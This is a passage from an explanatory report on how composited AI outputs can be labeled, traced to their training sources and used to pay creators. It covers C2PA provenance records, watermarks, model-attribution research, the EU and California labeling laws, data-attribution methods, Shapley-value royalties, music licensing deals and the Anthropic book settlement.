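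Disclosure rules are a lighter burden for producers. New York requires advertisers to conspicuously disclose any synthetic performer they know is in an advertisement. The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one, which is a trivial sum for a national advertiser. Norwood would need a label in a perfume commercial, but the law exempts advertisements for films when the character appears the same way in the film, so a trailer for *Misaligned* could run without one. It also exempts audio advertisements, so the narrator blended from ten actors could sell cars on the radio without disclosure. Where the law does apply, viewers cannot tell from a convincing face whether the advertiser has complied, so they have to trust it unless the file carries some record of how it was made.

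## Provenance standards: what Content Credentials record about a composite

The best-known format for such a record is Content Credentials, a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). A Washington Post article in the AI Incident Database lists Sony, Nikon, the Associated Press, Google, Meta, OpenAI and TikTok among the coalition's members. Cameras and programs that support the standard can attach a history to an image, video, audio recording or document, including where the file came from and how it was changed. This works well when a person assembles a composite from existing files, as Jeff Koons did with the legs from a magazine, but much less well when a model has blended its sources during training.

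### How a file carries its history

The record, called a manifest, consists of assertions, a claim and a signature, according to C2PA's *Content Credentials* (2026). Assertions are statements about the file, for example that a certain camera took the picture or that somebody cropped it. The claim lists the assertions, and the signature protects the claim against later changes.

One assertion ties the manifest to the file through a hash, a short code computed from the file's contents. Changing a single pixel changes the code. The company behind the camera or editing program signs the claim with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. C2PA keeps a list of the authorities it trusts to certify signers.

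If the hash and signature match, a viewer knows who signed the record and that nobody has altered the picture since. C2PA acknowledges that this does not show the record's assertions are true. If a dishonest company signed a generated picture as a photograph, the signature would still match.

For composites, the most useful part of the manifest is its list of ingredients. An ingredient can be the file an editor started from, a file placed inside the new one, or an input to a computation, such as the prompt for an image generator. If an ingredient has its own manifest, the program normally copies that in, so the recorded history can branch. The final file usually doesn't contain the original ingredients, so a viewer can't check them again. The program therefore checks each one when the editor adds it and records the result.

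C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to identify synthetic and non-synthetic content* (2026) gives separate standard labels for a picture that a model made from scratch, existing material that somebody corrected or extended with generative AI, and a mixture with at least one generated element. Another label marks human edits.

### An advertisement from a photograph, a generator and a retouching tool

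Suppose a photographer, Ines, takes a picture of a model, Ruth, wearing a watch, and licenses it to an advertising agency. The agency's designer opens the picture in an editing program, replaces the studio wall with a generated mountain lake, and uses an AI tool to smooth Ruth's skin. If every device and program supported the standard and filled in the optional fields, a viewer who opened the record would see roughly this:

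| Part of the record | What the viewer would see |
|---|---|
| Signature | The editing program's maker signed the file on November 12, 2026, and nobody has changed the picture since |
| Starting file | A photograph from October, with the camera's name; its own record was valid when the designer opened it |
| Added file | A mountain lake that a model made from scratch, with the model's name and version and the designer's prompt |
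| Edit | Generative AI altered a marked rectangle around the face |

A real record could contain much less. The program may leave out the rectangle if it doesn't track regions, and the prompt is optional. The list of edits may also be incomplete. Under C2PA's *Content Credentials*, a viewer can assume there were other edits unless the record states that it lists them all.

Ines would learn the most. Her photograph appears as the starting file, so she could show that the advertisement uses it even if the designer changed it heavily. She could also see whether the agency made changes her license forbids. Her name would appear only if she added it, because the ordinary signature belongs to the maker of the camera or program. CAWG's *Identity Assertion* (2024) describes an extension that lets a named person sign for their own role. With it, her credit could stay attached to the picture, which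 is what the programmers in the GitHub case wanted for their code.

Ruth would learn from the record that AI had altered her face, which matters if her contract limits retouching. The record would not name her, so she could not use it to find other advertisements that show her. If the designer had instead generated a face that looked like hers, the record would identify only the model that made it, unless the program had also kept the prompt. A prompt containing her name would be good evidence of deliberate imitation. But an advertiser who was imitating her would have a strong reason to leave the prompt out, and C2PA advises companies to get consent before including one, since prompts can contain personal information.

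Suppose the caption falsely accuses a rival watchmaker, Karl, of selling counterfeits. The record would give Karl the date and the editing program, but not whether the accusation was true or who wrote it. He hardly needs the record, since the advertiser's name is on the advertisement. A record would be more useful against an anonymous fake video of him, because it could lead him to the company whose system generated the video, and that company might know which customer requested it.

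### Why the list stops at the model

None of this would help Ines find out whether her landscape photographs had contributed to the lake. Editing programs record what happens while somebody uses them. The program could list her portrait of Ruth because the designer opened that file. The generator drew the lake using weights from earlier training, probably done at another company, and opened no photographs of lakes.

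C2PA's label for a picture made from scratch has the same limit. It means that the model did not directly use existing media as its main inputs. This accurately describes what happened when the designer entered the prompt, but it leaves out the model's training.

Companies may record more than the standard requires. In one of C2PA's examples, somebody asks a generator for a "pirate with bird on shoulder". The record contains the prompt, the model's name and a note that its developers trained it on ImageNet, a large research collection of photographs, but it does not name any of those photographs. In another example the model is private, and the record gives only its general type and a link to a web page about it. The newer AI disclosure is optional and requires only the type of model.

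The standard also allows a reference to the whole training set, with hashes that tie the reference to particular files. If a company published those hashes, Ines could look for the hash of her own picture to learn whether the picture was in the training set, which Andersen learned about her own work by searching LAION's datasets. But Ines would find only exact copies, since a resized version of her picture has a different hash. The reference would also be the same for every picture the model generated, like a full list of credits under Geddes's proposal, and the MIT experiment shows how hard it would be to write a separate list for each one.

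### Recognizing the model from the picture

Credentials are stored alongside the picture and anyone can remove them, whereas a watermark is part of the picture itself. Google's SynthID changes the pixels of generated images too slightly to see, in a pattern that Google's detector can look for. For text, SynthID slightly shifts the model's choices between suitable words, which leaves a statistical trace that is hard to detect in a short passage. A match means that an AI system using SynthID probably produced the content. The mark is meant to identify generated content, regardless of which photographs or books the model learned from.

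*Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images* (Livne, Jevnisek and Avidan, 2026) reports that watermarks depend on the company that runs the generator, and that most generated pictures in circulation have none. Its method instead uses traces that models leave unintentionally, much as each camera sensor leaves its own faint noise. The program cuts a picture into squares 64 pixels wide, guesses which generator made each one and combines the guesses. It needs only the picture, not the prompt or the model's weights.

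The program was trained on 750 pictures from each of 25 generators and then identified the right generator for 98.9% of 10,000 new pictures. Random guessing would have been right 4% of the time, and the best earlier method tested was right 62.0% of the time. On a harder set of pictures that other researchers had collected online from 27 generators, the program was right 95.0% of the time. It also remained fairly accurate on pictures that had been compressed, resized or cropped.

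These figures apply when the true generator is on the program's list. In another test, Livne and colleagues trained the program on 17 generators and tested it on pictures from those and ten others. It often detected that a picture came from an unfamiliar generator, but it did poorly on modified versions of the models in its training set, confidently assigning them to a close relative. Model-sharing websites host hundreds of thousands of versions, so identifying the exact one would often be impossible. An artist who wants to know which company built the underlying model may not need the exact version.

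Researchers can therefore sometimes trace a picture to its model when they cannot trace it to its sources. A model processes every part of every picture it makes, so it can leave a similar trace in all of them, while a single training photograph is usually replaceable. Evidence about the model is also easier to collect. Researchers can ask a generator for a thousand pictures and know which model made them. They cannot easily get a thousand pictures that certainly depended on Ines, and they would be choosing among millions or billions of candidates instead of 25.

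A court could therefore be fairly sure which model drew the portrait of the old sailor and still not know which painters to credit. Knowing the model doesn't always identify a defendant either, since anyone can run a freely downloadable generator at home. Livne and colleagues suggest that their method could help collect royalties on a model's outputs. A collecting society could use it to find out which company to bill, but not which artists to pay.

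### Marking and labeling laws

Lawmakers in the European Union and California have made some of this compulsory. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires generative AI providers to mark their systems' outputs in a form that software can detect. Anyone who uses such systems professionally must visibly label deepfakes. They must do the same for AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a human editor takes responsibility for it. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

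California's AI Transparency Act requires companies whose generators have more than a million monthly users to offer a free detection tool and put a hidden disclosure in pictures, video and audio. The disclosure must include the company's name, the system's name and version, the time of creation and a unique identifier. The penalty is $5,000 a day for each violation. The law does not cover text, so it would not apply to a false AI Overview.

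The EU gave existing AI systems four more months to start marking their outputs. California postponed its law from January to August 2026 and added duties for platforms and camera makers.

| Date | What starts |
|---|---|
| August 2, 2026 | EU: visible labels, and marking by newly released systems. California: duties of generators |
| December 2, 2026 | EU: marking by systems already on the market before August |
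| January 1, 2027 | California: large platforms must show users the provenance data they detect and must not knowingly remove it |
| February 2, 2027 | EU: providers must have a shared way to detect watermarks |
| January 1, 2028 | California: makers of new cameras and phones must offer to record a picture's origin |

The EU has also published a code of practice, which the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* describes as voluntary. Reed Smith's *Transparency obligations for AI-generated content* gives two reasons companies may sign it anyway: the Commission and the AI Board, a body of national representatives, found in July 2026 that the code is adequate for showing compliance, and regulators will mainly check whether signatories follow it. Signing is not conclusive proof that a company obeys the law, however.

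The Commission's guidelines from the same month include examples close to the watch advertisement. A product in front of a generated background needs no deepfake label, but an AI image that makes the product look better than it is needs one. Ruth's smoother skin is harder to classify, because the guidelines require disclosure when a film uses AI to make an actor look younger, and light retouching is a milder version of that. They also treat a realistic portrait of an invented person as a possible deepfake, because such a person could exist. A character like Tilly Norwood therefore needs disclosure in Europe, although it imitates nobody in particular.

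None of these marks or labels has to identify the training material behind an output. Both jurisdictions separately require developers to publish summaries of their training data, but these summaries cover the model as a whole and don't show which sources contributed to a particular picture.

### Lost and ignored records

Much of the information is lost before it reaches the viewer. In October 2025 the Washington Post uploaded a video from OpenAI's Sora to eight social media platforms, and only one told users that it was not real. The same month, Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, reported an audit of 516 posts, which found that five major platforms repeatedly failed to label AI content.

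Platforms were still labeling AI content inconsistently in March 2026, according to Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*. Its reporter made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI and posted them on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. LinkedIn and Pinterest did best. Labeling failed partly because companies put the same information in different places. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media* reports that Instagram recognized some images from Meta's generator as AI-made while LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not, evidently because they did not read the standard metadata field Meta had used.

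These audits came before the European and Californian duties began, so platforms may do better now. But even moderate losses at each step add up. If eight in ten generated pictures started with a record, and platforms kept half of those records and displayed a label for half of the ones they kept, viewers would see a label on only two in ten.

C2PA's remedy for missing metadata is to store a copy of the manifest online and find it again through an invisible watermark or a fingerprint, which is a code that stays much the same when the picture is compressed or resized. This could repair a lot of accidental damage, but only if somebody stored the manifest and the platform looks for it. The recovered record will also usually fail the hash check, because compression changed the file after the company signed it, so the viewer has to rely on a probable match instead of an exact one. Watermarks and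 other detection tools also have weaknesses. In August 2026, Indicator looked for AI detectors from 13 companies, found six and fooled five of them.

Adoption is growing. C2PA reported in February 2026 that more than 6,000 members and affiliates had live applications of the standard, and TikTok joined its steering committee in July. But audits of TikTok and other members show that membership does not ensure that posts are labeled. California's rule for platforms should do more, because it applies where records are often lost. The European guidelines only encourage labeling by platforms that merely host other people's posts.

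Security is also a concern. Golaszewski (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, calls the standard promising but advises against relying on it yet for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence. C2PA promotes it for journalism and for footage used in court. According to C2PA's specification, an attacker may be able to replace some of the padding in a file without changing the hash, although checking software is supposed to look for this. A court should therefore treat a valid record as useful evidence about a file and expect other evidence alongside it.

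A missing record is much weaker evidence, because a forger may have removed it, a platform may have discarded it, or the camera may have been too old to make one. C2PA answers "Maybe" to the question of whether people should distrust media without credentials. The standard will be most useful to people who want to prove where a file came from. If Ines keeps her original photograph with its signed record, she can produce it in a dispute with the agency, even if every platform has stripped the record from the copies.

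## Data attribution: dividing royalties by measured influence

In September 2025, a Swedish society that collects royalties for 100,000 music creators signed its first license with an AI company, a Stockholm startup called Songfox that lets fans make songs with AI (Desmarais, 2025). Songfox agreed to use the firm Sureel to trace each generated song back to the human works behind it, so that their creators could share the revenue. Content Credentials can't do this, because the recorded history of a generated file goes back only as far as the model.

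The society, STIM, spreads the fees for training equally over all the works in the license. The revenue from generated songs goes to the works that influenced them, as far as an attribution firm can measure that influence. If the measurements turn out to be unreliable, STIM will go by how the AI service used the works in training. STIM calls the technology "relatively new and untested".

Nobody has to prove infringement under this arrangement, because the songs are already licensed. The remaining problem is to estimate how much each song influenced each output and turn those estimates into payments.

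### Estimating influence without retraining

Retraining a model without each song in turn would cost too much, so researchers have developed several shortcuts, mostly for image generators.

Similarity search takes the least computation of the attribution methods. A program such as CLIP compares what the pictures show, and the training pictures closest to the output count as its sources. Similar programs exist for recordings. The search takes seconds, but its weakness is that it doesn't involve the model, so a song could get a high score even if the developer had never trained on it. Dai and Gifford's false attribution rate measures a related mistake, crediting the nearest artist when that artist's work made little difference.

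Influence functions come closer to cause and effect. They rely on the loss, a number that measures how badly a model predicts an item. An influence function estimates how the loss on an output would shift if one training item counted slightly more during training. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Attributing How, Not Just Which*, give the usual formula, which in plain notation is:

influence of item i on the output = g(output) × H⁻¹ × g(i)

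Here g(i) lists how the loss on training item i responds to a small change in each weight, and g(output) does the same for the output. H describes how sharply the total training loss curves around the finished model. Multiplying g(i) by the inverse of H estimates how far the weights would move if the item counted for more in training.

Suppose a model has only one weight, and g(i) is 6, H is 4 and g(output) is 2. Giving the item 0.01 of extra emphasis would move the weight by 0.01 × 6 ÷ 4, or 0.015, and lower the loss on the output by 2 × 0.015, or 0.03. A larger drop in loss means the item did more to help the model produce that output. Real models have billions of weights, and H has an entry for every pair of them, so researchers have to compress the lists first. The formula is also reliable only for small changes, and removing a whole catalog is a large change.

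In 2026 Sony's AI researchers published two methods based on machine unlearning. Murata, Takida and colleagues (2026), in *GUDA*, measure the influence of a whole group of training data, such as an artistic style. They make a copy of the model for each group and train the copy briefly until it has more or less forgotten that group. For a model that responds to prompts, they train the copy to treat a request for the forgotten style like a request for a different one, with the same subject. They then compare the two models:

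influence of group k = score of the full model − score of the copy without group k

The score estimates how probable the output is under each model. If a picture is much less probable under a copy that has unlearned Cubism than under the original, Cubist paintings probably contributed to it.

Serrà, Goswami and colleagues (2026), in *Training Data Attribution in Diffusion Models via Mirrored Unlearning and Noise-Consistent Skew*, work in the opposite direction. They make the model forget the output and look for training items that it now predicts worse. While raising the loss on the output, they keep training on the original data so that the model doesn't lose its other abilities, and they stop when the loss on the output is close to an untrained model's. Each training item then gets this score, averaged over 100 samples of random noise:

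score = (loss after − loss before) ÷ (loss after + loss before)

A loss that rises from 0.10 to 0.20 scores 0.33, while one that rises from 0.50 to 0.60 scores 0.09, because the second change is smaller relative to the starting loss. Serrà and colleagues acknowledge that the score doesn't prove that an item caused the output, but earlier studies found that the effect correlates with what happens when researchers unlearn the item itself.

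### How researchers test these methods

Murata and colleagues checked GUDA against actual retraining. They trained one model on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and ten more models that each left out a different class. They then generated 2,048 pictures and measured how often each method's most influential class matched the one found by retraining. They also fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on 60 artistic styles and repeated the comparison for 16 of them, with 320 pictures.

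| Method | Agreed with retraining on the top class (of 10) | Agreed with retraining on the top style (of 16) |
|---|---|---|
| GUDA (unlearning) | 72.7% | 45.6% |
| DAS (influence function) | 71.6% | Not tested |
| CLIP (similarity search) | 66.2% | 33.8% |
| D-TRAK (influence function) | 60.9% | Not tested |
| Random guessing | 10% | 6.3% |

GUDA was barely more accurate than DAS, but it took about two hours, compared with 35 for DAS and almost 208 for retraining. In the harder test, even GUDA usually identified a different style than retraining did. The retrained models in that test all started from the same version of Stable Diffusion, which had already been trained on a lot of art. The comparison therefore shows what the extra training in a style added, but not what the model would have been like if it had never been trained on that style.

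GUDA was much less accurate at ordering the places below first. On a scale where 1 means the same order as retraining and 0 means no relation, it scored 0.27 for the classes and 0.24 for the styles. Murata and colleagues consider the lower places less informative, which is reasonable when there are ten classes and most contributed almost nothing, but in a royalty scheme with 100,000 members, nearly everybody is in the lower places.

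To test their method against others, Serrà and colleagues generated 20 pictures, deleted the 2% of training items that a method ranked as most influential for each one, retrained the model and generated the pictures again from the same noise. If the ranking was good, the new pictures should differ from the originals more than they would after random deletions. Scores ran from 0.5, for a method no better than random, to 1. Their own method scored 0.90 on CIFAR-10, ahead of DAS at 0.79 and CLIP at 0.66. It scored 0.84 on a collection of art in ten styles, but only 0.76 on captioned photographs, the most varied collection, where CLIP and DAS both scored 0.72.

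An older unlearning method, which other researchers had already adapted to music, scored between 0.51 and 0.55 in these tests. When Murata and colleagues also tried it, it identified the right style 4.7% of the time, slightly below chance. It may work better on music, but that would need a separate test.

The most worrying result for a royalty scheme is that almost no two methods shared more than 35% of their top-ranked training items. Two honest attribution firms using different methods could therefore pay mostly different people for the same song. Serrà and colleagues write that current approaches are not reliable or robust enough for real-world use, and they present their own method as a step toward fixing that.

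### Why groups are easier to find than artists

Each class in CIFAR-10 is a tenth of the collection and looks unlike most of the others, so removing all 5,000 pictures of horses leaves the model no horses to learn from. But thousands of horses remain if researchers remove only one photographer's pictures. This is another case of attribution decay, because removing that source has almost no effect for an attribution method to detect.

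Serrà and colleagues' test has a similar limit. For each of 20 pictures, they removed 2% of the training items, or about 1,000 images, and they removed all 20 sets together, up to 40% of the collection. A good score shows that the removed images mattered jointly, but not that any single image or artist did. When the researchers deleted 40% at random, the new pictures looked strikingly similar to the old ones.

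Zhang and colleagues count an attribution as correct if the highest-ranked training images share the output's class, color or style. In one experiment they trained a model on blue triangles, blue circles and red circles, then asked for a red triangle. Their method's first choice was right 91% of the time, counting triangles as the correct source of the shape and red circles as the correct source of the color. This is a sensible test of whether a method can separate shape from color, but any red circle counted as correct, whoever drew it. A method could pass the same kind of test by tracing a landscape to Impressionism without identifying which Impressionists to pay.

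Computing time is another obstacle. GUDA took about seven minutes to prepare a separate copy of the model for each of its ten groups, using very small pictures. At that speed, preparing a copy for each of STIM's 100,000 members would take about 15 months, and scoring a single output against all the copies would take about four hours.

### Dividing the money with the Shapley value

Even perfect measurements of influence would not determine how to divide the money. Suppose an AI music service trains on three catalogs. A and B are interchangeable collections of piano music, and C is distinct. The service earns $60 with A, B, or both, and C adds $30, for a total of $90 with all three.

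The leave-one-out test pays A nothing, because the service could still use B, and pays B nothing because it could still use A. Only C gets paid, and $60 of the $90 goes to none of the catalogs. The Shapley value pays each catalog the average of what it adds over every order in which the three could join:

| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | $60 | $0 | $30 |
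| A, C, B | $60 | $0 | $30 |
| B, A, C | $0 | $60 | $30 |
| B, C, A | $0 | $60 | $30 |
| C, A, B | $60 | $0 | $30 |
| C, B, A | $0 | $60 | $30 |
| Average | $30 | $30 | $30 |

The Shapley value distributes the full $90 and gives A and B equal credit for the piano music. Each of the twenty painters of old sailors would get a share in the same way.

It also rewards cheating. If A's owner registers a duplicate of the catalog under another name, three interchangeable catalogs divide the $60 and get $20 each. A's owner now collects $40 instead of $30, and B's share falls to $20, although the service has gained nothing. If A's owner registered nine identical catalogs, the owner would collect $54 and B would get $6. The service could count each owner only once, but an owner could get around that by using a second company. Software that recognizes recordings could catch exact copies, but it would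 have more trouble if A's owner used AI to generate a new version of the piano music.

Counting owners also changes what honest people receive. Suppose A belongs to a label with ten pianists and B to one independent pianist. If the service counts owners, the label and the independent each get $30, which is $3 for each of the label's pianists. If it counts pianists, and any one of them could have supplied the style, all eleven get about $5.45 each. Somebody has to choose between these rules, and measuring influence more accurately won't settle the choice.

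Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI*, built a royalty on the Shapley value. They define the value of a set of catalogs separately for each output:

value of set S = log (probability of the output from a model trained on S ÷ probability from a model trained only on public-domain works)

An owner's royalty share is its Shapley value divided by the sum of all the owners' Shapley values, with negative values counted as zero. Wang and colleagues tested the idea with paintings by Van Gogh, Monet, Picasso and Rembrandt. They trained a model on other artists' work, then trained it further on different combinations of the four painters' work. For a picture in one painter's style, that painter received the largest share. When a picture mixed styles, the painters involved shared the royalties.

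For prompts that had nothing to do with the four painters, the shares were nearly equal. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the scheme doesn't favor anyone unduly. But the shares always add up to 100%, so the four would still receive all the royalty money for a picture their work had barely influenced. It would be better to make the total payment depend on how much the licensed works contributed overall.

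Four owners can form 16 combinations, ten can form 1,024 and twenty more than a million. Researchers can estimate the shares from a sample of combinations, or compute them during training, but Wang and colleagues expect the scheme to work best with a handful of large owners. The shares of very small sources would be tiny, and the randomness of training could swamp them. Wang and colleagues also assume that owners are honest, and leave the problem of people padding their collections with AI-generated images to later research. A Shapley royalty could therefore help a few record companies divide money among themselves, but each company would need some other way to divide its share among its musicians.

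### A royalty modeled on YouTube

In *Computational Copyright* (2023), Deng, Jiang and colleagues base their proposal on how music platforms already pay. Spotify divides its pooled subscription and advertising revenue according to each track's share of streams. YouTube's Content ID recognizes a song in someone else's video and sends revenue from the video to the song's owner. Under their "Generative Content ID", a training song that influenced a generated one would earn money much as a song used in a video does. They prefer this to a one-time fee because musicians' income would grow with the service.

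Their experiments used music, including proprietary recordings from the industry. Estimates related to influence functions correlated reasonably well with the results of retraining. They also compared influence with how similar the songs sounded, which is roughly what a court would consider. The two measures agreed on the most influential training songs but matched poorly overall.

Deng and colleagues conclude that similarity is a bad basis for royalties, which is right if royalties should follow influence. The same result is reassuring about copyright trials, because similarity and influence agreed when the match was strong, and a claimant with a good case usually has a strong match.

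In simulated payments, a platform could make musicians' incomes more equal or less equal by changing the distribution rule. Suppose five songs contributed 50%, 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of the measured influence on a generated song that earned $100. Using the same measurements, a platform could pay in those proportions, give the whole $100 to the top song, or give $20 to every song that contributed at least 5%. Musicians negotiating a license should therefore ask about the distribution rule as well as the accuracy of the software.

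### Licenses and payments so far

According to STIM's *License for AI services*, the society normally licenses only compositions, but the first version of this license also covers recordings from a selected catalog. A company needs a new license each time it retrains its model, and it must ensure that its songs don't erode the royalties of conventional music. It must also use a STIM-approved attribution provider. STIM initially requires monthly reports from the provider, partly to evaluate the technology.

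STIM's launch announcement, in CISAC's *STIM launches world’s first collective AI music licence*, described Sureel's attribution technology as "neutral, third-party". That description became harder to defend in June 2026, when Warner Music Group agreed to buy Sureel, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Warner Music Group acquires Sureel AI*. Sureel is to continue as a standalone platform that serves the whole industry, but one of the largest owners of music would own the firm that measures whose music influenced AI outputs, and songwriters have no way to check its results. An outside auditor could train a small model with and without a known catalog and see whether Sureel's report reflected the difference.

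Canada's equivalent society, SOCAN, approved Sureel's competitor Musical AI as an attribution partner in July 2026. SOCAN has more than 200,000 members, according to ArtistDirect's *SOCAN Partners with Musical AI to Secure Songwriter Rights in AI-Generated Music* (2026). Tracking comes before payment, as the title of Hypebot's *SOCAN and Musical AI to Track (and Eventually Pay) Creators* (2026) indicates. By early December, neither society appeared to have published any payouts based on attribution, and there was no sign of an independent public test of Sureel's or Musical AI's accuracy.

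Some companies avoid measuring influence. Water & Music's *How music AI attribution actually works* reports that LANDR, SourceAudio and Lemonaide divide money according to how much each rights holder contributed to the training set, while Musical AI, Sureel and Soundverse promise to track influence inside the model. The larger sums seem to depend on ordinary contracts. In September 2026, Suno released new models trained partly on music from Warner, BMG and Believe. ArtistDirect's *Suno Launches v6 AI Music Models with Licensed Catalogs* (2026) reports that these partners receive part of Suno's revenue and decide how to distribute it to artists. Warner's chief executive told his staff that its musicians would share in revenue from Suno's more than two million paying subscribers, according to Axios' *Warner Music CEO says "creation-based" revenue for artists and songwriters* (2026), but how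 much any one musician will get is not public.

Independent musicians face similar uncertainty. In November 2026 the distributor Symphonic licensed recordings from participating artists to Sonilo, which generates soundtracks for videos and promises reports on whose music contributed. The companies did not disclose the price. According to Hypebot's *AI Companies Want Independent Music. This Time, They're Asking Permission* (2026), Symphonic's general terms for AI licensing give artists 80% of the net revenue that Symphonic collects, with no guaranteed minimum. Artists must opt in with their whole account, not song by song, can't freely leave during their distribution agreement, and can't withdraw music from a model already trained on it. A musician who doubted the attribution reports would have little leverage.

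### Text

Language models make the problem harder, since they learn from far more authors than any music catalog contains. Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues (2026), in *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models*, describe attribution for these models as "still largely unsolved". Part of the difficulty is that commercial developers don't disclose their training data, and nobody can trace a sentence to a text they don't know about. It is also unclear what needs credit, since a newspaper's scoop does but a statement like "grass is green" doesn't. Software can sometimes match the wording of a fact to a source, but it can't trace a novelist's style this way.

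Wang and colleagues tested their royalty on a small language model, treating sections of a large text collection as the owners. For a medical abstract, the collection of medical abstracts received the highest value, followed by full medical papers, with a little for Wikipedia. The proceedings of the European Parliament received a negative value because training on them made the abstract less likely. These sections are enormous and obviously different, so the result doesn't suggest that the method could tell which of two cardiologists had influenced a sentence about heart failure.

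Retrieval is much simpler, because the operator logs the pages it retrieves and can pay their owners without estimating anything. However, some of those pages may have nothing to do with the answer, as in the Munich case.

Wührl and colleagues doubt that one method could suit everybody. They propose that creators, readers, publishers, platforms and AI companies in each field negotiate what needs credit and why. Developers would then build a system for that purpose and test whether it achieved what the parties wanted. The reasons matter because some people want money and others want recognition. A blanket license might satisfy the first group without any tracing, but it wouldn't help a travel blogger become known as an expert unless readers saw her name.

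This is good advice about where to begin, but it relies on bargaining between very unequal parties. Wührl and colleagues themselves note that large platforms have refused to negotiate even when legislation pushed them to. Writers also have mixed interests, since some who want payment for their own work illustrate it with AI-generated pictures.

### How accurate a royalty has to be

According to Venable's *Attribution, Compensation, and Economics* (2026), some companies argue that detailed attribution is unrealistic. The tests mostly support them for any single output, but a royalty doesn't have to be right about every song, because some errors cancel out.

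Suppose a service generates ten million songs a month and pays one cent per song into a royalty pool, for a total of $100,000. A guitarist who supplied 0.1% of the influence should receive $100. Suppose also that the estimate of her share is typically wrong by one percentage point on each song, which is ten times her share. If the errors are random and independent, they largely cancel out over ten million songs, leaving her $100 payment off by about 30 cents. Wang and colleagues suggest analyzing only a fraction of outputs to save money. With 10,000 songs, her payment would typically be off by about $10, which is tolerable for her but not for a musician owed $1.

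Other errors never cancel out. If the software regularly mistakes the guitarist's playing for that of a more famous musician and gives him a third of her credit, she loses $33 every month. Luck in training can have the same effect. If researchers estimate her influence by comparing the model with a copy trained without her, and that copy happens to be slightly better than it should be, every song's estimate will be too low. A royalty scheme therefore needs to be unbiased and hard to manipulate more than it needs to be precise about any particular song.

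A court deciding on infringement has one output and one claimant, so it can't rely on averages. Civil courts generally require a claim to be more likely true than not, and GUDA's score of 45.6% would fall short of that even with only sixteen styles to choose from. A much better score wouldn't decide the case either, because one song can influence another without the second copying protected expression. GEMA showed copying by comparing its lyrics with ChatGPT's answers, without measuring influence.

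Mistakes also have different consequences in royalty payments and infringement cases. A collecting society that underpays a songwriter by $10 can add it to the next payment, but an operator that wrongly loses an infringement case may have to withdraw a product. It is reasonable to pay royalties on evidence that no court should accept, provided recipients can check the method and challenge the result.

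STIM could send the same month of songs to two approved providers and compare the payments each would produce. If the providers disagreed as much as the image methods did, STIM's fallback of paying according to use in training would be fairer than paying according to either report.

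## Payment without tracing: the Anthropic book settlement, blanket licenses and levies

The largest copyright payment authors have won from an AI company did not require anyone to measure how much their books influenced a model's outputs. Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in 2024. A year later, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion for downloading books from pirate websites. Copyright owners had to show that Anthropic had taken a file of their book, but not that Claude had ever written anything like it.

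### Which books Anthropic paid for

Anthropic bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings and scanned the pages. It also downloaded more than seven million pirated files, mostly from Library Genesis and the Pirate Library Mirror. In June 2025 Judge Alsup ruled that the training and the scanning were fair use, but that keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not. According to Skadden's *Fair Use and AI Training* (2025), the plaintiffs had offered no evidence that the model's outputs infringed their works.

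The ruling still left Anthropic facing large damages. Owners of registered works can claim a fixed sum per work, normally at least $750 and up to $150,000 for deliberate infringement. For the 482,460 books the parties eventually listed, the total could have been between $362 million and $72 billion. But the authors might have lost at trial or on appeal, so both sides had reason to settle.

Under the *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), a book qualified if it came from one of the two pirate collections, it had an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent number, and its owner had registered it with the US Copyright Office within five years of publication. The registration also had to happen before Anthropic downloaded the book or within three months of publication. The lawyers could check all this from public registers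 and the collections' metadata.

Owners are entitled to the settlement money because Anthropic downloaded their books, although AP (2026) describes it as payment for using pirated books to train Claude. Anthropic stated in the settlement that it had not used any part of the two collections to train a commercially released model.

The settlement covers Anthropic's past copying and training. Owners keep their claims over outputs and over anything Anthropic did from August 25, 2025 onward. Anthropic must destroy the pirated files but doesn't have to credit anyone. Some objectors wanted Claude to name its sources, and one wanted Anthropic to delete its models. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who took over the case after Alsup retired, held that these requests went beyond the settlement and approved it in July 2026.

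### One author's payment

The lawyers first asked for $300 million in fees and received about $101.5 million, according to Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement Receives Final Approval* (2026). Class Counsel's *Status Report* (2026) states that about $991 million remained after fees and costs and that owners had claimed 449,731 works, so the first payment was $2,203.56 per work.

Anthropic still owed $450 million. Subtracting the rest of the lawyers' fee leaves about $933 per work, which brings the total to roughly $3,136 per work before interest. Authors and trade publishers split this equally unless their contract says otherwise, so a novelist with one listed book would get about $1,568. A self-published author who owns all the rights would keep the whole amount.

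Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins* that payments began reaching authors in the week of November 23. The last installment was due by September 2027, but Entangled Text (2026) reports in *Anthropic's $81.3 billion IPO makes the last $450 million owed to authors* that the company's stock market listing made it due within 30 days. The remaining appeals concern only the lawyers' fees.

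If the settlement had paid according to use in commercial models, the novelist would have received nothing for the pirated file, assuming Anthropic's statement is accurate. A fund could instead pay according to how much outputs drew on each book. Suppose 1% of the books accounted for half of that use. Each of those would earn about $156,800, and the others would average $1,584, of which the novelist would get $792. Equal payment per book roughly doubles her share, at the expense of a few very popular authors.

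Equal payment per work also favors whoever owns the most works. If a publisher's half of each payment is $1,568, a publisher with 10,000 titles on the list would collect about $15.7 million. That is reasonable in a case about taking files, since Anthropic took 10,000 of the publisher's books, but it would be harder to defend in a scheme meant to reward influence.

### Market dilution

Alsup's ruling also rejected market dilution, the most ambitious argument about composited outputs. A fair use defense depends partly on whether the copying harms the market for the original. The usual harm is substitution, where someone reads a book's text in a chatbot instead of buying the book. Market dilution is harm from outputs that don't resemble any particular book. For example, existing romance novels may sell less if a model trained on them lets people publish thousands of new ones a week.

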